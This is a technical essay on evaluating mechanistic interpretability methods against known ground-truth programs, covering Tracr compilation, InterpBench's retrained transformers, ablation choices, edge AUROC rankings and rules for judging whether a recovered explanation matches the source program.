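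The compressed network may be running the same program in another encoding. One test is to swap target positions between inputs. The list 3, 1, 2 has target positions 2, 0, 1. If these are replaced with 0, 1, 2, the target positions from the list 1, 2, 3, the program leaves every token where it is and returns 3, 1, 2. A network passes if it gives the same output after the same swap. Networks that store positions as one-hot vectors or as numbers can both pass, because causal abstraction lets a researcher translate between encodings. Cosine similarity compares the vectors without translating them, so it can fall even when every swap gives the right answer. However, Lindner and colleagues compared vectors, not the results of swaps, and near-perfect accuracy does not guarantee that the compressed network would pass.

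The case for calling it another program starts with Tracr's requirement that programmers label each variable categorical or numerical, which makes the encoding part of the source program. Tracr's attention heads accept only categorical keys and queries, and `sort_unique` uses `target_pos` as a key when it moves each token to its place. The program would not compile if `target_pos` were labelled numerical.

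The two encodings also behave differently when a researcher averages them:

| Value of `target_pos` | One-hot vector | Number |
|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| average of the two | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 |

If positions are stored as one-hot vectors, averaging tokens from positions 0 and 2 gives a token that weakly encodes both positions. If positions are stored as numbers, the average encodes position 1, which neither input had. Mean ablation produces such averages, but interchange interventions never do.

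The first reading is good enough for a benchmark that scores circuits, because the same layers still compute and use the position, but a benchmark that scores probes would need new labels. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, since the labels are no longer exact ground truth. They also see an opportunity, because such discrepancies might show how networks tend to represent things, without the need to reverse-engineer a whole model.

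### Training a network to follow the program

Compression does not change the architecture. Gupta and colleagues point out that a component that was all zeros before compression is still all zeros afterwards, so they train new transformers to imitate compiled ones.

Their method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and others introduced in 2022. IIT is the reverse of distributed alignment search. That search keeps the network fixed and learns the alignment, while IIT fixes the alignment and trains the network. For example, a researcher might decide that a certain MLP will stand for `is_x`. In each training step, the researcher swaps `is_x` between two inputs in the compiled network, swaps the chosen MLP's output between the same inputs in the new network, and penalises any difference between the two answers:

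L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π_V)).

Here H is the compiled network, L is the new one, b and s are the base and source inputs, V is the chosen variable, and Π_V is the part of L assigned to V. IntInv is the output after the swap. Since the alignment is fixed, a flexible map cannot produce the match by itself.

The gap that Gupta and colleagues found is that IIT never intervenes on components outside the alignment. They illustrate it with a network of three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit. The network can have perfect accuracy and pass every swap of that node while the other two still affect the output. This could happen if the aligned node computed 3x + 2, the second node added x and the third subtracted it again. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, the swaps would give:

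| Node swapped | Aligned node | Second node | Third node | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| aligned | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| second | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| second and third | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first two rows, so it would accept this network. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for the third:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, U)).

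U is a component outside the alignment and y_b is the correct answer for the base input, so the loss penalises the network whenever swapping U changes the answer. A third loss penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

This still allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the aligned node computed only 3x and another node always added 2. Swapping the aligned node would give the source's answer, and swapping the other node would change nothing, so all three losses would be zero even though part of the formula was outside the circuit.

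Swapping one outside component at a time can also miss heads that back each other up. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) imagine two spare heads that both do the job of a head in the circuit. A later MLP could compare the heads and ignore whichever one disagreed, so swapping either spare head would do no visible harm. They propose choosing each outside component with 50% probability and swapping all the chosen ones together. This sometimes swaps one component and sometimes several, so it can catch both the backup heads and the pair that cancels out in the table.

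### The 86 networks in InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues count 85 that imitate Tracr networks and one that imitates a simplified version of the name-completing circuit in GPT-2. Later users of the benchmark count 84 of the first kind and two of the second. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs, and 59 came from an existing collection called TracrBench.

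Each MLP in a compiled network corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while compiled ones usually have one or two, so some of the new heads don't correspond to any part of the program. The retrained `frac_prevs` network has two layers, and its circuit consists of the first layer's MLP and one head in the second layer.

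The retrained network's weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of different versions of the `frac_prevs` network with that of an ordinarily trained one, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr version and 0.16 for the retrained version.

The evaluation covers the name-completing model and 16 of the models based on programs. The researchers trained each one until it reached 100% on both IIA and strict IIA, which is the share of swaps of outside components that leave the answer unchanged. Because training stopped at these scores, they are not an independent finding, but the researchers did measure them on held-out validation inputs. Most of the other 69 models, which they trained later with the 50% rule, fell just short of 100%. The list-reversing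 model, for instance, reached 99.978% and 99.996% on the two measures. Retraining failed outright in 21 of 30 later attempts by Tan and colleagues.

### What happens when the outside components are zeroed

Gupta and colleagues also measured how often removing a single component changed the answer. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted any shift of at least 0.05 as a change. When they trained networks with IIT alone, swapping some of the components outside the circuit had large effects. With the strictness loss, these effects almost vanished. Mean ablation gave the same result, but zero ablation did not. The table shows the effects of components outside the circuit in three of the models. "Case 4" computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "open" minus the fraction that are "close".

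| Model | Removal method | Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 4 | interchange | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Case 4 | mean | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Case 4 | zero | 0.169, 0.750, 0.960 | 1.000 |
| `frac_prevs` | interchange | 0, 0, 0.02 | 0.09 |
| `frac_prevs` | mean | 0, 0, 0 | 0.09 |
| `frac_prevs` | zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.428 |
| Spam detector | interchange | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
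| Spam detector | mean | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Spam detector | zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.100 |

In Case 4, zeroing a typical component that supposedly plays no part in the program changed three quarters of the answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that the result may only confirm the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

The spam detector supports the second reading. Zeroing its circuit components changed no answers, although swapping them always did. Anyone who trusted zero ablation there would discard the real circuit and keep a component outside it.

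Constant contributions are a good explanation for Case 4. In the 3x + 2 example, zeroing the node that always adds 2 makes every answer wrong, but swapping it or replacing it with its average changes nothing. The results across tasks also fit this explanation, since losing a constant shifts a numerical answer directly but may not change which category scores highest. Case 4 and `frac_prevs`, the only two of the 16 models with numerical answers, had by far the largest effects. Of the 14 that choose between categories, eight showed no effect, and the largest effect in the other six was 0.113.

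If that is what happened, both readings are partly right. The circuit explains why answers differ between inputs but omits something the network needs to produce them. The `one` dimension in compiled networks raised the same problem, although there the weights showed where the constant was and what it did. In a retrained network, gradient descent can put constants in any spare component.

Constant outputs can't explain everything, though. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all the outside components at once with their averages. If those outputs were all constant, this would have changed nothing, but accuracy fell to 52.5% in Case 4 and to zero in `frac_prevs`. The models that choose between categories kept accuracies between 63.2% and 100%.

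When the researchers accepted larger errors for `frac_prevs`, accuracy was 28.9% with errors of up to 0.1 and 84.1% with errors of up to 0.25. But an error of 0.25 is enough to turn 1/2 into 3/4, so the circuit alone does not compute the fractions properly. The components outside the circuit must vary, with effects that are individually small but large together. Backup behaviour could cause this, and so could many small errors that add up. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components at once can also put a network into a state it never normally reaches, and that realistic models probably have the same problem.

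The 100% scores therefore show that the circuit's components respond to swaps as the program's variables do, and that swapping any single component outside the circuit does not change the answers. They do not establish that the network runs the program and nothing else.

### What the program still says about a retrained network

Even inside the circuit, retraining preserves less of the program than one might infer from the scores. The training losses apply only to whole heads and whole MLPs. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network, W_QK selects the earlier positions and W_OV carries the marks, but Gupta and colleagues note that a retrained head may split the work between them differently. They therefore count a whole head as found if a circuit-finding method picks any part of it.

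Retraining also doesn't determine how `is_x` is encoded, since the losses compare only final answers. The retrained MLP could write the letters themselves into the stream, and the head could pick out each "x" as it averages. Such a network could score 100% on both measures. The description "the MLP stores the letters, and the head finds the x's" might therefore be true of the retrained network, even though it is false of the compiled one.

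This matters for benchmarks that use the program to label components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) labels 163 components in 84 InterpBench models by tracing each one back to a variable in the RASP source. It labels the `frac_prevs` MLP an "indicator", which detects "x", and the head an "aggregator". One of the AI agents tested in the paper noticed that the size of the MLP's output differs between "x" and other letters, and proposed swapping outputs between the two kinds of token to see whether the answers change as if the mark had flipped. Passing that test would be consistent with the label, but a network that stored the letters would pass it too. Checking whether the MLP's output also distinguishes "a" from "b", and whether that difference affects the head's output, would show more about how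 the computation is split between the two components.

A label that treats `is_x` as a coarse summary would be correct in either case, because knowing the letter is enough to know whether it is an "x". An evaluator would be wrong to reject the more detailed answer on the grounds that the program puts the comparison in the MLP.

Different programs can also have the same reference circuit. Tan and colleagues left out 48 of the 84 models because each had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept. Many of the later programs apply one function to each number, such as squaring, cubing or doubling it, and Tracr can compile any of these into a single MLP. A method that returns that MLP has found the right circuit whichever function it computes, but someone still has to examine the MLP's inputs and outputs to tell squaring from cubing.

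## Ways to score a recovered explanation against the program

An evaluator can compare a recovered explanation with the program by text, function, circuit edges, response to interventions, or the set of networks each describes. Each comparison misses different mistakes. For example, a method that finds the right MLP but doesn't distinguish squaring from cubing gets a perfect score if the evaluator compares circuits, but fails if the evaluator compares functions.

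Suppose six methods have examined the weights of the `frac_prevs` network and returned these answers:

- *Source*: the three lines of code as the author wrote them.
- *Letter codes*: the four-line version that first gives each letter a number and then checks for the number of "x". Tracr merges these two steps, so it compiles to the same network.
- *Complement*: the program that marks every token except "x" and subtracts the fraction from 1.
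- *Three letters*: the program that marks a, b and c separately and subtracts all three fractions from 1.
- *Table*: a list of all 1,364 inputs with the right outputs.
- *Wrong letter*: the source program with "a" in place of "x".

The first two answers should pass and the last should fail. The table is true but explains nothing, and the three-letter program reaches the right outputs by steps that the network does not take. The complement is mostly a change of notation, apart from its subtraction. The scoring rules treat them as follows:

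| Answer | Same text | Same function | Same edges | Same response to swaps | Equivalent interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Letter codes | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Complement | fail | pass | partial | pass | probably pass |
| Three letters | fail | pass | partial | depends on the maps | fail, with linear similarity |
| Table | fail | pass | no edges | pass | fail |
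| Wrong letter | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |

For the edge column, the evaluator compiles each program and compares its connections with the four that the `frac_prevs` network needs. Comparing edges is the only rule that accepts a program with the wrong letter, so the rules can't be ranked simply from strict to lenient.

### The same text

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a neural network to read the weights of a Tracr model and write out its RASP program. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one to get training data. Their decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from the speech-recognition model Whisper. It treats each weight matrix as one token and writes four tokens for each line of code, one for the operation and three for its inputs. (`frac_prevs` would apparently not have qualified,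 because they discarded programs that average numerical values over several positions.)

The decompiler was tested on 1,000 new programs in two modes. In the first, it received the correct program up to each token it had to predict. In the second, it received only its own earlier output, as in real use.

| Decompiler's output | Sees the correct program so far | Sees only its own output |
|---|---|---|
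| identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
| compiles | 60% | 91% |
| computes the same function | 41% | 73% |

The paper's headline figures, more than 30% exact matches and more than 70% functionally equivalent programs, come from different modes. In the realistic mode, the two rates differ by 47 percentage points, so scoring by exact match would count nearly two thirds of the working programs as failures.

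In one such pair, one program takes the absolute value of a count, while the other keeps the count if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. Counts are never negative, so the two programs always give the same result. Tracr would presumably build the same lookup table for both, so the weights would not reveal which one the author wrote. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that different programs in their data may compile to identical weights.

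Exact match may still be right to reject some of the working programs, though. In a sample of 10,000 of the programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% had duplicate text. Some of the decompiler's working programs may therefore compute the right function by a different algorithm, as the complement program does. The share of correct decompilations is between 26% and 73%. An evaluator could narrow this range by compiling each answer and comparing its weights with the original's, ignoring the order of the dimensions. Letter codes would pass this test, but the complement program would fail it.

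Giving partial credit for matching tokens does not help. In the decompiler's notation, the source version of `frac_prevs` has 12 tokens, and the version with the wrong letter changes only one of them, so it scores 92%. The letter-codes version would score much lower because its extra line shifts the later lines out of place. The two test modes show a similar problem on a larger scale. When the decompiler saw the correct beginning, it produced more exact copies but fewer working programs. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that it could not keep its choices consistent without seeing its own earlier lines.

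### The same function

Comparing functions avoids these problems if the evaluator specifies which inputs and outputs count. The wrong-letter program agrees with the network at every position on 62 of the 1,364 inputs, those containing only b's and c's. If only the last position counts, they agree on 350, those with equally many a's and x's. If every input and position counts, the wrong-letter program fails, but the table still passes.

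Before any other check, it is worth testing whether the retrained network gives the same answers as its program on new inputs. Tan and colleagues ruled out 21 of their 30 candidates this way, because scoring a method against a program that the network doesn't match would have made no sense.

Huang and colleagues look for short programs that match a network's behaviour. They study transformers trained in the ordinary way, which have no source program to compare against. They rewrite the whole network in their own dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each route through the network. This version reproduces the network's behaviour if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but it is enormous. They then use trainable switches to remove lines that make little difference, and replace learned matrices and MLPs with simple named operations where they can. A decompilation succeeds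 if the program makes the same predictions as the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that succeeds.

In finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became a 16,201,616-line program. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. The networks had trained on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens. For eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages, the method worked on networks that could also handle longer inputs, up to 150 tokens. It failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs.

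The resulting program may not be unique. Huang and colleagues report that changing the random seed or the length penalty can change the program, though the programs are often similar. They extracted two quite different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats. One uses an elementwise operation to record triples of letters, and the other uses only selectors and averages. Both may be correct if the networks learned different solutions, so an evaluator using either one as the reference could mark a correct answer wrong.

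A program can also pass the 90% threshold, which they say they chose "based on common sense", while making systematic errors. A program for `frac_prevs` that was wrong on every input beginning with two x's would still match on 1,279 of the 1,364 inputs, or 94%.

A failed decompilation is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues mostly take it as a sign that the network has no short program, but they concede that their method can miss one, for example when layer normalisation cannot be made linear. Compiled transformers have no layer normalisation and are known to have a short program, so a failure on one of them would show that the method had missed it.

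### The same edges

Most circuit-finding methods can give every edge a score, so the evaluator has to judge the whole ranking. The usual measure is edge AUROC, the area under the ROC curve that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the reference circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

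The `frac_prevs` network has four reference edges and 11 unused ones, which make 44 pairs of one reference edge and one unused edge. Suppose a method ranks three reference edges first, then three unused edges, then the last reference edge. The first three each rank above all 11 unused edges, and the last ranks above eight, so the area under the ROC curve is (33 + 8)/44 = 0.93.

A method that swaps activations between inputs of equal length would give the edge from the input to Attn 2 a score of zero, the same as the 11 unused edges. Each of those ties counts as half, so the method's area under the ROC curve would be (33 + 5.5)/44 = 0.88. The area would be 1 if the reference were based on the same ablation as the method.

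The area doesn't measure what the components compute. The wrong-letter program has the same four edges as the source, so its area is perfect. The complement is much closer to the truth but scores lower because its circuit passes through MLP 2.

Tan and colleagues found many such coincidences in InterpBench, the collection of retrained transformers, while training a graph neural network (a network that takes graphs as input) to predict circuits in transformers it had not seen. For a fair test, no test circuit could also appear in the training data, so they looked for duplicates. They compared the programs' text and structure, checked whether any two provably behave identically, and compared the circuits themselves. This is how they found the 48 models whose circuits duplicate those of eight others.

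Those 56 models have only eight distinct circuits. Someone who knew each model's exact circuit and nothing else about it could name the right program for at most eight of the 56.

The score also depends on how the evaluator draws the ROC curve. In their main results, Tan and colleagues follow the MIB benchmark, cutting each ranking at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines. On `frac_prevs`, these cuts would keep 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15 edges if sizes are rounded down. The flawed ranking above has three reference edges in its first three places and all four in its first seven, just like a perfect ranking. Both would therefore get an area of 0.97, although using every threshold gives the flawed ranking 0.93 and the perfect one 1.

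This choice changed which method came first on the study's 16 test networks. With ten sizes, EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), had the highest median. EAP uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several intermediate points. PGExplainer, which Tan and colleagues had adapted from graph learning, came second at 0.950, and their graph neural network came third at 0.946. When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC came first.

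| Method | Edge AUROC, every threshold (median) | Share of chosen edges that are correct (median) | Performance kept (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.831 |
| Graph neural network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.820 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.861 |

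The third column limits each circuit to the size of the reference. The last measures how much of the model's performance the circuits retain, averaged over circuit sizes. (The graph neural network's AUROC comes from a different configuration, because the new way of drawing the curve also changed which configuration did best in validation.)

The graph neural network has an area of about 0.95, yet only about half of the edges it ranks highest are correct. This can happen because the reference circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the edges. A method can rank most of the unused edges near the bottom, which gives it a large area, and still make many mistakes near the top. Subnetwork probing on edges, by contrast, has one of the lowest areas but keeps almost as much performance as ACDC, since a circuit can preserve a network's behaviour without containing the reference edges.

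Gupta and colleagues had ranked five of these methods on 16 other InterpBench models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.10). ACDC was significantly but only slightly better than edge-based subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from that method about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 74% against node-based probing and 91% against plain EAP, which came last.

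Plain EAP did better than both kinds of probing in Tan and colleagues' later test when they used every threshold. The two studies used different sets of models, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make any general ranking doubtful. Gupta and colleagues also found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until swaps gave perfect results. They suggest the small gradients may have hurt plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients. If so, part of the ranking reflects how the benchmark was made.

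### The same response to swaps

Interchange interventions test what a component's value stands for, which comparing edges does not. When MLP 1's marks on the base input "x a c x" are replaced with its marks from the source input "a x x a", the network's output changes to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The wrong-letter program fails the test because it predicts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Letter codes passes even though the compiler merged away its extra variable, `code`, because the letter dimensions after the idle Attn 1 can represent it. Overwriting an "a" with an "x" in those dimensions, before MLP 1 reads them, has the same effect as changing `code` from 1 to 4.

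The table passes too, because it has no internal variables to swap. An evaluator who reports interchange intervention accuracy should therefore also report how many internal variables the answer has and where each one is.

The result for the three-letter program depends on which alignment maps the evaluator permits. Allowing only maps to single dimensions would exclude the three-letter program. But the same rule could also exclude the source program on the network that Lindner and colleagues compressed, because variables share dimensions there.

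### The same set of networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This rule does not compare the explanations directly.

To make this exact, the paper fixes a class Π of permitted alignments and writes Π⁻¹(A) for the set of networks that implement interpretation A under some alignment in Π. The distance between two interpretations is

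d(A₁, A₂) = d_H(Π₁⁻¹(A₁), Π₂⁻¹(A₂)).

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any network in either set to the nearest network in the other set. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if d_H is below a chosen limit ε.

This rule correctly rejects the table, because the networks that implement the table are not the same set as those that implement the source program. Every network that computes the right fractions implements the table, including networks that work nothing like `frac_prevs`, but far fewer implement the source program.

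The result depends on Π. If the evaluator permits every alignment and the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem hold, all five answers with the right function become equivalent, so applying this rule amounts to comparing outputs.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the paper estimates equivalence with congruity, the score that separated the sorting programs from the counting programs. In each of n rounds, the researchers make a harmlessly altered copy of each network. They then check, for each network, whether its activations are at least as close, under linear maps, to those of its own copy as to those of the other network. If s of these 2n checks succeed, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. For two indistinguishable groups, about half the checks succeed, so s/n and the score are both about 1.

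The paper also applied congruity to the name-completing task in two families of trained models, GPT-2 and Pythia, making ten variants of each by altering components outside the known circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

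An evaluator could turn congruity into a scoring rule by compiling a method's answer and comparing the result with the original network. The complement network should score close to 1 against `frac_prevs`, because a linear map can turn `not_x` into `is_x` using the constant `one`. The three-letter network should score lower, because its attention layer writes three separate fractions and no linear map can recover all three from the single fraction in the original. This seems a reasonable way to separate matching explanations from non-matching ones, although the measure would not detect the subtraction in the complement network's MLP 2.

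However, the formula can give a perfect score of 1 to two groups of networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose one group's networks are all at distance 1 from each other, the other group's are at distance 3, and networks from different groups are at distance 2. Networks in the first group are always closer to their own variants, while networks in the second never are, so s/n is 1 and the score is 1. This could happen when the networks that fit a detailed explanation form a tight cluster among the more varied networks that fit a vague one. Reporting the two halves of s separately would reveal the problem.

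### What an evaluation must specify

Five choices have to be fixed before a score on `frac_prevs` has a definite meaning:

| Choice | Two options | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | every position, or only the last | the wrong letter matches on 62 inputs or on 350 |
| Ablation | zero, or resampling between inputs of equal length | the reference has four edges or three |
| Level | lines of code, or heads and MLPs | the answer has three parts or two, since `prevs` and `frac_prevs` share a head |
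| Permitted alignment maps | single dimensions, or any invertible linear map | the three-letter program fails or passes |
| Equivalence rule | identical weights after compiling, or linear similarity | the complement fails or probably passes |

The evaluator also has to give the formula for the score, including the thresholds, because changing the thresholds alone changed the winner in Tan and colleagues' comparison.

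A sensible standard for methods that return a program for an uncompressed Tracr network would be to test the answer on all 1,364 inputs at every position, then compile it and compare its weights with the network's. The source and letter codes would pass, and the other four would fail. An evaluator who accepts `not_x` as notation could allow a variable to appear with its values reversed, but still require some component to carry out each step of the program. The complement would then fail on the original network only because of its subtraction.

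That standard cannot be applied to a retrained network, because its weights will not match anything Tracr produces. The evaluator has to rely on swapping whole components instead, and should say which other programs in the benchmark have the same reference circuit.
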